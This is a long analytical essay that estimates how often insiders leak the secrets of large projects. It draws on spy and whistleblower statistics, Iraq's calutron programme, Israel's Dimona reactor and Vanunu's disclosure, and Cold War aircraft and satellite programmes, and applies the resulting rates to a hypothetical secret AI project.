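Surveillance can stop a spy early, and undercover operations can keep a secret from a rival even when an insider is willing to sell it. Of the spies who began after 1989, 28% never passed anything on and another 21% lasted less than a year. Some dealt only with undercover agents. Brian Orr, a computer engineer, sold data about military satellites for $5,000 to an FBI agent he thought was a Chinese official.

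It is hard to tell how much the fear of prison deters insiders from talking. Only 12% of the spies who began before 1980 received sentences of less than five years, compared with 42% of those who began after 1989, yet the rate of known spying hardly changed. But the Soviet Union, their main customer, also collapsed, so the effect of punishment is impossible to isolate from these figures. In the whistleblower sample, at least 17% worried about legal consequences, while 43% feared retaliation at work and 47% feared what others would think of them.

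### What makes them more likely to talk

Insiders who fear what they are building may want to expose it, but there is no estimate of how often such people leak. The whistleblower study suggests that moral alarm can outweigh the fear of losing a career, since 57% to 67% of its subjects suffered retaliation and many had expected it. But the study includes only people who spoke up, so it may exaggerate how often alarm outweighs that fear.

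Having a safe place to go should also make insiders more likely to talk. Eight of the spies who began before 1990 defected before prosecutors could try them, and Velazquez moved to Sweden, which will not extradite her. Whistleblowers need someone who will act on what they report as much as they need protection, and at least 40% of those in the sample had doubted that anyone would act. Beri and Baker also cite a 2023 review of experiments in which financial rewards made people more likely to report wrongdoing. This is one reason to expect that an official whistleblower programme would lead more insiders to talk.

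### A range of rates

The table applies these rates to the middle AI project from earlier, assuming that 380 insiders know the secret for two years, or 760 person-years. The upper rate for average clearance holders takes the 1980s figure and assumes that investigators caught only one spy in ten. For deliberate public leaks, the lower rate counts identified leakers among all clearance holders, and the upper rate is Grimes's estimate from the FBI scandal.

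The Los Alamos rate is more relevant if a rival already suspects the project and has contacts among its researchers. The lower rate underestimates public leaks from any project whose staff strongly disagree about its safety.

| Type of leak | Rate per million person-years | Result for the middle project |
|---|---:|---:|
| Careless talk that security officers notice | 3,600 to 7,500 | 3 to 6 cases |
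| Careless talk that exposes the project to the public | 0 to 15 | Up to a 1% chance |
| Spying, at the rate for average clearance holders | 0.4 to 12.5 | 0.03% to 0.9% chance |
| Spying, at the rate for Los Alamos | 300 to 900 | 20% to 50% chance |
| Deliberate leak to the public | 0.08 to 245 | 0.006% to 17% chance |

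## Iraq's nuclear weapons programme before 1991

The rates in that table come from workforces in the United States, where an unhappy employee could usually find a reporter, a congressman or a foreign diplomat to talk to. In Saddam Hussein's Iraq, people could be killed for doing so. For most of the 1980s, Iraq had thousands of staff trying to build an atomic bomb. Foreign governments did not learn the main method Iraq used to enrich uranium, or where it did so, until after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War of early 1991.

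They did suspect that Iraq wanted a bomb. During the crisis after Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in August 1990, the Washington Institute, a think tank, observed that Iraq had long concentrated on nuclear weapons. According to The New York Times' *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program* (1991), American intelligence analysts thought that a crash effort might produce one crude bomb in less than a year, but that regular production was five to ten years away. In Pozen's terms, the programme's existence was a shallow secret, while its method, size and most of its locations were much deeper ones.

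### Staff and cost

*Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (Davis and Kay, 1992) gives the most widely quoted estimates: the programme employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers, and cost $5 billion to $10 billion between 1981 and 1991. Davis and Kay had both inspected Iraqi sites after the Gulf War for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that checks whether countries are diverting nuclear material to weapons. The U.S. Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993) gives more than 20,000 people, but it took this number from Kay, so it is not independent confirmation.

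Other estimates are lower. Experts told The New York Times in September 1991 that the programme had employed 10,000 or more scientists, technicians and other workers. NTI, a nuclear security non-profit, puts the combined staff of Iraq's atomic energy commission and its secret weapons organisation at about 7,000. Fox News reported that Jafar Dhia Jafar, the programme's scientific head, said when he presented his memoir that about 8,000 people were involved "directly or indirectly" by the end of 1990. The lower figures probably leave out most of the builders and factory workers.

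The scope of the cost estimate is also unclear. NTI gives $5 billion to $10 billion for uranium enrichment alone, while Davis and Kay give the same range for the whole programme.

### A method that experts had written off

Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind a bomb needs. Almost all the rest is uranium-238, which is slightly heavier. Bomb makers usually want at least 90% uranium-235. The two kinds are chemically almost identical, so bomb makers have to separate them by weight.

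Electromagnetic isotope separation does this with a large magnet. The machine, called a calutron, gives uranium atoms an electric charge and fires them in a beam through a vacuum chamber. The magnetic field bends the beam into a curve whose radius is proportional to the square root of the atoms' mass. In several of Iraq's machines the radius was about one metre, so the radii for the two kinds of uranium differed by about 6 millimetres. After half a circle, the two beams would be 13 millimetres apart, far enough for separate containers to catch them.

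The method is very slow. A beam of 150 milliamps, the strength Iraq was aiming for, carries about 0.2 grams of uranium-235 a day. Even if nothing were lost, one beam would take about 180 years to deliver 15 kilograms, which Davis and Kay treat as enough for a bomb. The United States had used large numbers of calutrons to make weapons material at Oak Ridge during the Manhattan Project, then stopped using them for that purpose. American analysts remembered them as slow and inefficient, and expected Iraq to use centrifuges, which separate uranium gas by spinning it at high speed.

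Davis and Kay explain why calutrons suited Iraq better than the analysts thought. The analysts had judged calutrons mainly by their efficiency, but Iraq also cared about what it could buy without raising questions. It could buy the vacuum equipment, electronics and machine tools without special export licences. It rejected another method, gaseous diffusion, partly because buying the supplies would attract attention. Iraq also had cheap hydroelectric power, much of it unused. Its engineers started from unclassified Manhattan Project data and added modern computer controls, which they expected would keep the machines running more than half the time.

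### Two targets and 21 sites

On 16 January 1991, just before the bombing began, the American target list contained two nuclear sites, the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad and a uranium mine at Al Qaim. By the end of the war the list had grown to eight nuclear sites, and the Defense Intelligence Agency considered only one still operational. By October, however, UN inspectors had found 21. The U.S. Air Force survey concludes that the air campaign had no more than "inconvenienced" the programme. It attributes this to poor intelligence and to planners' failure to think through how Iraq might hide or move its equipment.

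Four days into the bombing, General Norman Schwarzkopf, the American commander, said he had "very high confidence" that Iraq's nuclear reactors were thoroughly damaged. *Arms and Saddam* (Dombey, 1991) pointed out that these were two small research reactors at Tuwaitha that foreign countries had supplied. Another site, Furat, was never attacked because the Pentagon took it for a general industrial plant, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iraq Nuclear Site Never Hit, U.S. Says* (1991).

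The most important site was Tarmiya, 45 kilometres north of Baghdad, where Iraq was installing its first large set of calutrons. American analysts knew about the buildings but thought they might be a centrifuge plant or a missile factory. Early in the war, a plane diverted from another mission hit the largest building with a few rockets. Reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people carrying equipment out of it, a precaution that gave outsiders a clue, as precautions had at Los Alamos. Heavy air raids soon destroyed Tarmiya and an identical complex at Ash Sharqat, which planners had apparently linked to Iraq's missiles.

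Tarmiya had a 175-megawatt substation, so it could draw more power than the 100,000-chip AI data centre described earlier. The builders laid the main supply line underground and put up no anti-aircraft defences or rows of fences, although the surrounding area was a military exclusion zone. Foreign analysts could therefore see a large industrial site without working out what it was for.

### The engineer and the trucks

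The first UN inspectors arrived in May 1991. According to the IAEA, the press had speculated for years about secret nuclear work, but there was no hard information, and one of the team's first aims was to trace a suspected centrifuge programme. At Tarmiya, the inspectors ruled out a centrifuge plant but were unsure what the largest building had contained.

During the inspectors' visit, an Iraqi electrical engineer fled the country and described a huge project to enrich uranium with electromagnets. Davis and Kay say his testimony made it much easier to understand Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat. Inspectors found the equipment partly because of him and partly because observers had noticed Iraqis repeatedly burying, digging up and moving large round objects that looked like parts of magnets.

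On 23 June, inspectors tried to enter a military site that seemed to hold some of this equipment. Guards kept them out for three days, and by then the site was empty. On 28 June they arrived unannounced at another site, near Fallujah. Guards again refused them entry but let some of them climb a water tower, from which they saw about 100 trucks leaving through the back. Other inspectors drove around the site, caught up with the convoy and photographed the equipment while Iraqi security men shot at them. Iraq admitted to its enrichment programmes in early July.

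In September, Kay led a team in Baghdad that found bomb designs and records of the programme's staff and purchases. Security forces held the inspectors in a car park for four days before both sides agreed to copy the documents. A Pentagon official told The New York Times that a recent defector had identified the building and the room, but Davis and Kay say the target "had been known for some time". These accounts could both be true if inspectors already knew about the building and the defector told them which room to search.

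### Why so few insiders talked

Scientists in the programme had good reason to fear the government. Jafar had spent time in prison in the early 1980s before he agreed to lead the weapons work. The engineer who fled in 1991 had trained abroad and returned in May 1990 to get his family out of Iraq, but the authorities made him work on the secret programme. The state controlled who could travel, and it could punish the relatives of anyone who escaped alone.

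Fear may not have been the only reason people kept quiet. Jafar complained to inspectors that the world had not punished Israel for bombing Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and colleagues who shared his anger may have wanted the programme to succeed. Iraq's intelligence service also took part in the programme, and inspectors later obtained several hundred pages of documents about the service's role, according to FAS.

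Most insiders could probably have revealed only part of the programme. According to FAS, it was extensively compartmentalised and used different names for the same place. Ash Sharqat, for example, was also called al-Fajr. The weapons organisation called itself Petrochemical-3, so someone who overheard a worker mention it would probably have thought it made plastics or fertiliser.

Iraq also disguised its purchases. The state electricity company ordered iron cores for the magnets from a European foundry, specifying a rough shape to avoid suspicion, and Iraqi factories finished them. Intermediaries bought machines for making centrifuges. The inspectors thought that some manufacturers might not have known Iraq was the customer, but that the intermediaries certainly did. The IAEA reported that Iraqi officials were still trying to conceal their purchases in November 1991, and Kay told the US Senate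 that they had filed the serial numbers off equipment (the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Sleuth Credits Allied Data on Iraq*).

Former officials disagree about how much foreign help Iraq had. In an interview translated by MEMRI, Alaa Tamimi recalled that Saddam had told Jafar to build the bomb without foreign resources. Khidhir Hamza, another former official, told Middle East Quarterly that Iraq imported equipment but designed and built the plants itself. The inspectors' findings support Hamza's claim about imported equipment, but a Yugoslav company built the Tarmiya plant to Iraqi specifications. The company's foreign employees could go home and talk, though they may not have known what the buildings were for.

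International inspections gave insiders little chance to speak up. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bans most countries from acquiring nuclear weapons, but the IAEA checked only the nuclear material that Iraq declared. Its inspectors visited the reactors at Tuwaitha while Iraqi scientists were building experimental calutrons elsewhere on the site. The agency could request special inspections but had never done so, and no other country had asked for one in Iraq. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) finds that this system repeatedly missed undeclared facilities, and that its failure in Iraq led governments to strengthen it considerably.

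### Clues that outsiders missed

The programme was not completely hidden. Erkman, Gsponer and colleagues (2005) say in *The origin of Iraq's nuclear weapons program* that one of them and several other physicists already knew about its origins in the late 1970s, and tried without success to warn their governments and the public. Jafar's memoir instead dates the quest for a bomb from Israel's attack in June 1981, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Iraq Nuclear Scientist Publishes Memoir* (2005). Each side has an interest in its version, since the physicists want credit for their warnings and Jafar's dates put the blame on Israel. Davis and Kay consider Iraq's original intentions for the reactor unknown.

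In 1989, US customs officers seized 27 large vacuum pumps on their way to Iraq, and experts guessed that they were for uranium enrichment. But the next year, customs approved the export of four high-voltage power supplies that might have been useful in calutrons. After Iraq released its Western hostages in December 1990, American officials found particles on some of the hostages that suggested calutron work, but did not consider the evidence conclusive.

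Exposure requires someone to believe the information, and analysts who expected centrifuges were slow to recognise signs of anything else. Even after inspectors began to uncover calutrons, some experts found it hard to believe that Iraq had relied on them so heavily. A low leak rate calculated from the Iraqi case may therefore partly reflect clues that analysts received but misunderstood.

### What changed after the defeat

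Iraq hid its calutrons for about nine years before admitting to them a little over four months after the ceasefire of 28 February 1991. The New York Times reported that by late September, at least three officials with detailed knowledge of the programme had fled to allied intelligence agencies.

If the staff grew steadily from almost nobody at the start of 1982 to 7,000 at the end of 1990, they worked roughly 31,500 person-years in total. No insider is known to have exposed the calutrons to a foreign government in that time. By the rule applied above to careless talk on the Manhattan Project, the leak rate was probably below 3/31,500, or 95 per million person-years. At Grimes's high rate of 245 per million, there would have been about eight such exposures.

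In the seven months after the ceasefire, the same 7,000 people accumulated about 4,100 person-years. Three defected in that time, a rate of about 730 per million person-years, which is eight times the earlier upper limit and within the range for spies at Los Alamos. Even the lower end of the 95% confidence interval, 150 per million, is above the earlier limit. Counting all 27,000 people lowers the rates before and after the war by the same proportion, so it doesn't change the comparison between them.

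Several things changed at once, so it is hard to say which made people talk. The government was weaker, and foreign intelligence agencies were eager to hear from Iraqi scientists. Inspectors could also check a defector's story, which made it more valuable. Kay told the Senate that the inspectors could not have operated without allied intelligence. The rate from before the war is therefore a poor guide for a project whose staff can leave the country, and it may not apply even to a police state that has lost control.

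Iraq kept some secrets for much longer. In August 1995, Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law and the former head of Iraq's military industries, fled to Jordan. Iraqi officials then told the IAEA about a crash programme begun soon after the invasion of Kuwait, and blamed Kamel for withholding the information. The Arms Control Association says that Iraq denied ever having had a weapons programme until 1995, but the inspection report that Davis and Kay quote records an Iraqi admission in October 1991. Iraq may have admitted to some weapons work while still denying that it had decided to build a bomb. The IAEA had carried out 573 inspections by July 1997, according to Iraq's National Monitoring Directorate.

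Experts still disagreed about how close Iraq had come to building a bomb. Davis and Kay estimated that Iraq was 18 to 30 months from having enough material for one bomb, though they did not know whether all 70 calutrons planned for Tarmiya's main building would have worked as designed. Only eight were running when the war began. Jafar estimated that Iraq was about three years from having a bomb.

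British analysts concluded after the 1991 Gulf War that Iraq could have had its first weapon by 1993, two years earlier than they had thought. The Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation of the 2003 war, found that this underestimate made British intelligence assessments lean towards the worst case in the years before the false weapons reports of 2003.

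## Israel's Dimona reactor and Mordechai Vanunu

Israel's nuclear secret became public in 1986, when a laid-off technician named Mordechai Vanunu gave a British newspaper about 60 photographs of the site at Dimona, in the Negev desert, where Israel made plutonium for bombs. The United States had known about the reactor there since 1960.

A reactor turns some of its uranium fuel into plutonium. To use it in a bomb, workers have to dissolve the spent fuel in a reprocessing plant and extract the plutonium. A reactor can have peaceful uses, so Israel hid the reprocessing plant even more carefully than the reactor. *How Israel Deceived the U.S. and Built the Bomb* (Cohen and Burr, 2025) describes the project as "a secret within a secret".

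### Construction and discovery

France agreed to supply the reactor in October 1957, and construction began in early 1958. In February 1959 Norway agreed to sell Israel 20 tons of heavy water, which allows a reactor to run on natural uranium. Cohen and Burr argue in *The U.S. Discovery of Israel's Secret Nuclear Project* (2015) that Israel aimed its secrecy mainly at the United States, which might have pressed France to cancel the deal.

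American officials missed several clues. In April 1958 the head of Israel's atomic energy commission told a US diplomat about plans for an "experimental" reactor, but intelligence analysts thought he meant a small one that an American company was building at Soreq. In June 1959 Norway's foreign ministry told a US official about the heavy water, but the memo stayed in the middle ranks of the State Department for 18 months. U-2 spy planes also photographed the excavations in 1958. Dino Brugioni, who worked at the CIA's photographic centre, recalled that analysts had judged it a "probable" nuclear site and that President Eisenhower did not react when he saw the pictures. It is still unclear whether Eisenhower chose to ignore the evidence.

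The earliest declassified American document to mention Dimona dates from August 1960. An employee of the company that had built the Soreq reactor told US diplomats that French workers were building a much larger one near Beersheba. He had heard about it from the director of an Israeli oil company.

Israeli officials gave contradictory cover stories for the reactor. Addy Cohen, a Treasury official, was giving the American ambassador a helicopter tour when somebody asked about the building site. Cohen said it was a textile plant, and later explained that he had made this up on the spot. Other officials called it a weather station, a metallurgical research centre or an agricultural experiment station, and one told an American aid official that it was a military installation. By late 1960, foreign military attachés had photographs that clearly showed the reactor's dome.

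In November 1960 Henry Gomberg, an American professor of nuclear engineering, visited Israel as a guest of its atomic energy commission. His hosts were careful about what they told him, but someone at a research institute mentioned that the institute expected to work with gram quantities of plutonium. Gomberg concluded that Israel had a large secret project and told the US government. On 8 December an American intelligence estimate found that making plutonium for weapons was at least one of Dimona's main purposes.

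News that the United States had discovered the reactor reached the public within two weeks, partly because John McCone, the head of the US Atomic Energy Commission, leaked it to reporters. On 21 December Israel's prime minister, David Ben-Gurion, told parliament that the reactor was for peaceful purposes.

Dimona's builders had been working for almost three years by then, about as long as the large AI project described earlier would take to build its site and train its model. An official American review concluded that analysts could have understood Israel's intentions at least a year sooner from information they already had.

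### How Israel managed the American visits

Two American scientists toured Dimona on 20 May 1961 and left satisfied that the Israelis had hidden nothing, according to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents. President Kennedy wanted regular inspections, and in 1963 he warned Israel that American support could be "seriously jeopardized" without reliable information about the reactor. Prime Minister Levi Eshkol, Ben-Gurion's successor, agreed to periodic visits.

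According to Cohen and Burr (2021), in *How Israel Built a Nuclear Program Right Under the Americans' Noses*, the State Department asked for two full days at the site in January 1965, with access to operating records and permission to take independent measurements. Eshkol refused, insisting that the Americans were guests, not inspectors. They got ten hours on a Saturday, and the Israelis ended the visit before the team had seen inside every building. The team still reported that it had seen enough to judge what was happening there.

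The reprocessing plant was underground and had six floors. The French company Saint-Gobain built it under a separate contract and finished it in about 1965, and Israel began making weapons-grade plutonium the next year. Before each American inspection, Dimona's staff spent weeks disguising what the visitors might notice, and none of the teams found the plant. Cohen and Burr count eight visits between 1961 and 1969, while Jewish Virtual Library's *Israel, the United States, and the Dimona Inspections, 1964-65* (2020) gives nine.

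In March 1967 the State Department's intelligence chief reported that sources in Tel Aviv had described a finished or nearly finished reprocessing plant at Dimona. He suggested that the next visitors look into it. They went in late April and reported that no such plant existed or was under construction, although the plant had been making plutonium since 1966. About a month after the visit, on the eve of the Six-Day War, Israel assembled its first nuclear devices.

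It is unclear whether those visitors had seen the March report. A US intelligence committee had already correctly described the reprocessing plant in December 1960, according to Burr and Cohen (2024) in *1960 Intelligence Report Said Israeli Nuclear Site Was for Weapons*. But every later American estimate they know of treated the question as open until the late 1960s. By the definition of exposure used here, the secret survived these leaks because the government that received them did not believe them.

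The visits were also weak inspections. Baker reports that the strongest version of the international nuclear inspection system, which makes it easier to investigate suspected secret sites, has no known major failures. Israel never let the Americans search Dimona that way. In 1969 President Nixon secretly agreed to accept Israel's nuclear status as long as Israel kept quiet about it, which gave the American government its own reason to protect the secret.

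### A technician with a camera

Vanunu worked at Dimona from November 1976 to October 1985, according to *Plutonium and Tritium Production in Israel's Dimona Reactor, 1964–2020* (Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin, 2021). He spent much of that time in the reprocessing plant, which the Israelis called Machon 2. Only 150 of the site's 2,700 employees worked there, and they needed a special pass. These staff numbers come from Seymour Hersh's *The Samson Option* (1991), as reproduced on the blog Exploring Real History (2018).

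Vanunu had a junior job, but it took him to several parts of the plant, and he sometimes worked at night. *Revealed*, the *Sunday Times* article that made the story public (Hounam, 1986), reports that security officers had become worried about his political contacts with Arab students. He still smuggled in a camera, and on two consecutive nights in September 1985 he photographed a control room and models of bomb components, among other things. Dimona laid him off that autumn, along with 180 others, to save money. He had already taken the photographs, so the layoff cannot have prompted them unless he knew it was coming.

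Vanunu left Israel in January 1986 and eventually reached Australia with two rolls of undeveloped film. A Colombian journalist, Oscar Guerrero, offered the story to the *Sunday Times* but exaggerated it so much that it was hard to believe. In *Mordechai Vanunu*, Hounam recalls flying to Sydney and spending two weeks checking the details with Vanunu before bringing him to London.

The newspaper showed the photographs and a transcript of Vanunu's account to Theodore Taylor, a former American bomb designer. Frank Barnaby, a physicist who had worked at Britain's nuclear weapons laboratory, questioned Vanunu in person and looked for scientific mistakes. Both found him convincing. Meanwhile, Guerrero took copies of the photographs to the *Sunday Mirror*, which decided he was a fraud and published a story about him on 28 September. The photographs had much more effect when experts could also question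 Vanunu.

*Defiant Israeli whistleblower walks free after 18 years in jail*, a web forum post by AYOUB that reproduces later *Sunday Times* reports, describes how Israel caught Vanunu. The newspaper told the Israeli embassy in London what it planned to publish. The next day Vanunu met a woman who called herself Cindy and claimed to be an American touring Europe. She worked for Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. He flew to Rome on 30 September, and Mossad agents seized him within two hours after he cleared customs. They took him to Israel by ship.

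Some of the newspaper's senior staff wanted to delay or drop the story because their only witness had vanished and the paper had published forged Hitler diaries a few years earlier. The editor, Andrew Neil, published it on 5 October. Israel admitted in November that it was holding Vanunu but would not explain how he had got there. Vanunu told reporters how by writing the details on his palm and pressing it against the window of a prison van, as the Macau Daily Times recounts. A court tried him in secret and sentenced him to 18 years in prison, and he spent nearly 12 of them in solitary confinement. After his release, Israel barred him from travelling abroad or speaking to foreigners.

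### What the public already knew

Much of Vanunu's story was not new. Ten years earlier, 62% of Israelis polled were convinced that their country had the bomb, according to MERIP's *Recipe for an Israeli Nuclear Arsenal* (1986). In 1982 the French writer Pierre Péan published a book describing France's help with the reactor and the reprocessing plant. Vanunu added testimony under his own name, photographs and technical details that others could check.

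His details also gave outsiders a better idea of how much Israel had made. The *Sunday Times* estimated that it had 100 to 200 weapons, ten times the usual estimate, and was producing 40 kg of plutonium a year. Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin consider Vanunu's account genuine but think that 40 kg is too high. He had reported that one unit processed 20.9 litres of liquid an hour, each containing about 0.175 grams of plutonium, and that the plant ran day and night for about 242 days a year:

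0.175 × 20.9 × 24 × 242 ≈ 21,200 grams, or about 21 kg a year

The higher figure came partly from the number of finished pieces of plutonium that Vanunu saw each week. He had no way of knowing whether some contained plutonium from older weapons, so even an insider who describes his own work accurately can be wrong about the whole project.

The table shows when different audiences learned each part of the secret.

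| Secret | US government | Public |
|---|---|---|
| A large reactor at Dimona | Between July and December 1960 | December 1960 |
| A reprocessing plant beside it | Reports from 1960 onwards, but official doubt until the late 1960s | Péan's book in 1982, Vanunu's photographs in 1986 |
| Approximate size of the arsenal | Unclear | Vanunu's account in 1986, which Israel has never confirmed |

### The leak rate

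The relevant secret for estimating a leak rate is the one Vanunu made public, detailed proof that Israel was making nuclear weapons. The plant had been running for about 20 years. If 150 people worked there throughout, they accumulated 3,000 person-years, and one exposure gives a rate of about 330 per million person-years (95% confidence interval 8 to 1,900). Counting all 2,700 employees instead gives 54,000 person-years and a rate of 19 per million (0.5 to 100).

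Both calculations assume that staff numbers stayed constant and leave out former employees, although Vanunu had left almost a year before the story appeared. If 5% of the plant's workers had left and been replaced each year, the former workers would have added 1,500 person-years by 1986. That would lower the rate from 330 to about 220 per million. Including the plant's French builders would lower it further.

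The calculation also has the same bias as Grimes's. Dimona is famous partly because somebody exposed it, so the true rate for similar sites is probably lower. The interval is wide enough to include both Grimes's high rate of 245 per million and the upper limit of 95 per million for Iraq's scientists before the Gulf War.

In the middle AI project, 380 knowing insiders would have to keep the secret for two years. At a yearly rate of 330 exposures per million insiders, the exposure formula gives a 22% chance that one of them would expose it publicly, with a confidence interval from 0.6% to 76%.

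The rate would be much higher if leaks to the American government counted. If the Tel Aviv sources of 1967 worked in the plant, which is unknown, somebody there talked within about two years of its completion. That is one leak per 300 person-years, ten times the rate for public exposure, though officials did not act on the leak.

### What exposure changed

Vanunu's disclosure shows that one junior employee can reveal what a government has hidden for two decades. But it hardly changed official policy. Israel still neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons, and Cohen and Burr write that no American president since Nixon has publicly acknowledged them. Israel's reaction also made the story more believable. *Israel's nuclear ambiguity*, an article about the disclosure, cites how quickly Israel brought Vanunu home for trial as a sign of how seriously it took him.

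The discovery in 1960 had more effect because it led to the visits, which forced Israel to run an elaborate deception for years. But Eisenhower's officials avoided confronting a friendly country in their last weeks in office. They discussed withholding economic aid, though apparently they never did.

Cohen and Burr think that an earlier discovery might have ended the project. In 1958 or 1959 Israel still depended on France and Norway, and American pressure on either supplier could have stopped the work. Their claim is plausible but can't be tested, and it assumes that the United States would have been willing to press its allies. By 1986 Israel had a working reactor, a reprocessing plant and a stock of weapons, so publicity could no longer stop it from getting the bomb. A secret AI project would similarly be easier to stop while it was waiting for foreign chips than after it had trained its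 model.

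## Classified aircraft and spy satellites

During the Cold War, the United States paid private companies to build its most secret spy planes and satellites. The engineers lived in ordinary towns, could resign when they liked and could easily have found a reporter. In those respects they were more like today's AI researchers than Iraq's scientists were. Several of these programmes involved more than a thousand people, yet important details stayed secret for decades.

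### The U-2 and A-12 spy planes

In 1954 the CIA hired Lockheed to build the U-2, which could photograph the Soviet Union from 70,000 feet. Only 25 people worked at the project's headquarters, according to the National Security Archive's notes on a CIA history of the programme. To hide the first payment, the CIA's project manager, Richard Bissell, mailed a cheque for $1.25 million to the home of Lockheed's chief engineer, Kelly Johnson (National Security Archive, 2013).

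The CIA expected the U-2 spy plane to have at most two years of safe flights before Soviet air defences caught up. According to *Archangel* (Robarge, 2012), a history by the CIA's chief historian, the Soviets tracked the U-2 from its first mission in 1956. The American public learned about the flights almost four years later, after Soviet forces shot down a U-2 on 1 May 1960. Soviet leaders could have publicised the flights earlier, but only by admitting that they couldn't stop them.

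The U-2's successor, the A-12, flew at more than three times the speed of sound. Lockheed tested it at a remote site in Nevada, where over 1,800 people eventually worked. Three shuttle flights a day brought in staff. The Air Force helped find pilots without telling their commanding officers what the job was, and air-defence radar stations had instructions not to report very fast aircraft. When an A-12 crashed in May 1963, officials told the press it was an ordinary fighter and made witnesses sign secrecy agreements.

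A plane is hard to hide once it flies, and this one needed at least 86 miles to turn at full speed. Airline crews saw it, and people on the ground reported UFOs. The editor of *Aviation Week* hinted that he knew about secret work at Lockheed and would not let a competitor publish first, so somebody had probably already talked. The Defense Department also struggled to explain the Air Force's spending on its own versions of the plane.

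On 29 February 1964, about four years after the CIA approved construction of the A-12 spy plane, the White House announced a new aircraft called the "A-11". The announcement was a cover story. The Air Force displayed an interceptor based on the A-12, while the A-12 itself and the CIA's role stayed classified. The *Los Angeles Times* called the project one of the best-kept secrets in military history, in an article that This Day in Aviation reproduces. Many people guessed that the CIA was involved, but the agency did not release its main records until 2007.

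### CORONA

CORONA was the first American spy satellite programme. In February 1958 the Defense Department publicly cancelled a planned reconnaissance satellite, and the CIA and Air Force restarted the work in secret. They could not hide the rocket launches, so they said the satellites carried biological specimens to prepare for human spaceflight.

The CIA's *CORONA Program History, Volume II, Governmental Activities* (1976) describes how officials hid the paperwork. A contracting officer signed the main agreement with Lockheed under a false name. The project's accountants recorded its funds under the U-2's accounts, because a new account would have raised questions inside the CIA.

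To make the cover story believable, the government had to plan some real biomedical flights. White House budget officials wanted to know why these cost so much, and the review that followed drew more people into decisions about the programme. An AI project with an elaborate cover story could have the same problem, because auditors who examine the fake activity may have to learn why it exists.

CORONA's first successful flight was in August 1960, and its 145th and last launch was in May 1972. Lockheed, General Electric, Eastman Kodak and several other companies worked on it. The programme remained officially secret until 1995, when the government announced that it would release about 800,000 of the satellites' photographs (*Corona Comes in From the Cold*, Air & Space Forces Magazine).

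### HEXAGON

A later satellite, HEXAGON, provides better evidence about individual employees because many of them have given interviews. It flew 20 missions between June 1971 and April 1986. The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which runs American spy satellites, declassified it on 17 September 2011, according to the NRO's *Declassified Records*.

The optics company Perkin-Elmer won the contract for the cameras in 1966 and built them in Danbury, Connecticut. More than 1,000 people in the area worked on them at one point in the 1970s, according to ABC13's *Decades later, a Cold War secret is revealed* (2011), which includes interviews with retired workers. The FBI questioned applicants' relatives, neighbours and former employers. Clearance could take a year, and while they waited, new employees did minor tasks in a building they called "the mushroom tank" because everyone inside was in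 the dark about the project.

People in Danbury could see that something big was going on, because Perkin-Elmer had put up a new 270,000-square-foot building and was hiring engineers from all over the Northeast. An NRO report compared the problem to hiding an elephant and recommended answering questions with "What elephant?" Employees were to ignore reporters and confirm nothing.

Most of the people who worked on the HEXAGON spy satellite seem to have kept it secret, even at home. One man told his wife only that he built test consoles and cables. Danbury's mayor did not find out until 2011 that his father had worked on HEXAGON. Phil Pressel, an engineer on the project, kept the secret from his wife for 46 years, according to The Space Review.

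Suppose 1,000 people worked on the cameras throughout the 20 years from 1966 to 1986, a total of 20,000 person-years, and none of them publicly revealed the details. The rule applied above to careless talk on the Manhattan Project then gives a leak rate of at most 3/20,000, or 150 per million person-years. If all 1,000 also kept quiet for the next 25 years, the limit falls to 67 per million.

The evidence that nobody talked is weak, however. The interviews were with retired workers who meet weekly for coffee and are proud of having kept the secret, and a former colleague who had talked would probably not join them. Aviation magazines also mentioned a satellite called "Big Bird" while HEXAGON was still flying. Reporters could have learned about it by watching the launches in California, but an insider at one of the companies involved might have helped them.

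### The F-117

The F-117 was an attack aircraft with a shape and coating that made it very hard to detect by radar. Lockheed began full development in November 1978, and the plane first flew in June 1981, according to Air Combat Command's *F-117A NIGHTHAWK (Retired)*. The Pentagon did not confirm the plane's existence until 10 November 1988.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Secret Doings at Tonopah* (1993) follows one of the first pilots, Al Whitley. In 1980 a colonel asked him to take a job flying A-7s, an old type of attack plane, and made him decide before he left the room. Whitley learned the unit's real purpose only after several months there. Officers told the pilots one at a time, so anyone who seemed unsuitable could have left knowing only the cover story.

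The unit flew from Tonopah, a remote airfield in Nevada. Passenger jets flew most of the airfield's 2,500 inhabitants in from Nellis Air Force Base on Mondays and back on Fridays. Many people at Nellis knew where the jets were going but did not discuss it. Whitley's wife knew not to ask where he spent the week.

In July 1986 an F-117 crashed in California. The Air Force closed off the site and refused to identify the plane. Soon afterwards the *Washington Post* quoted unnamed defence sources saying that about 50 stealth aircraft were ready for combat, roughly twice the true number. Another newspaper described the facilities at Tonopah within days. A second F-117 crashed in October 1987, followed by an A-7 whose pilot belonged to the same unit as the man killed in the 1986 crash. The A-7s were part of the unit's cover story, but they became a clue when reporters noticed that it seemed to have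 the only ones left in active service.

The *Post*'s story allows a rough estimate of the leak rate. If Tonopah's workforce grew steadily from nobody in early 1981 to 2,500 in late 1988, it had accumulated about 5,000 person-years by the time the story appeared. One leak in 5,000 person-years is 200 per million, close to Grimes's high rate of 245. But the sources may have worked at the Pentagon, since they gave the wrong number of aircraft, which people at Tonopah could have counted. If so, the calculation leaves out many people who could have talked, and the rate is too high.

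The Pentagon confirmed the F-117's existence because it could no longer justify the cost of hiding the plane completely, but it kept the details secret. In 1990, the tanker crews who refuelled F-117s on their way to the Persian Gulf did not receive the plane's refuelling data.

### The Glomar Explorer

In March 1968 a Soviet submarine carrying nuclear missiles sank in the Pacific. The CIA decided to lift it from a depth of more than three miles, using a ship built for the job, the Hughes Glomar Explorer. The billionaire Howard Hughes agreed to pretend that the ship was his and that it would mine the seabed.

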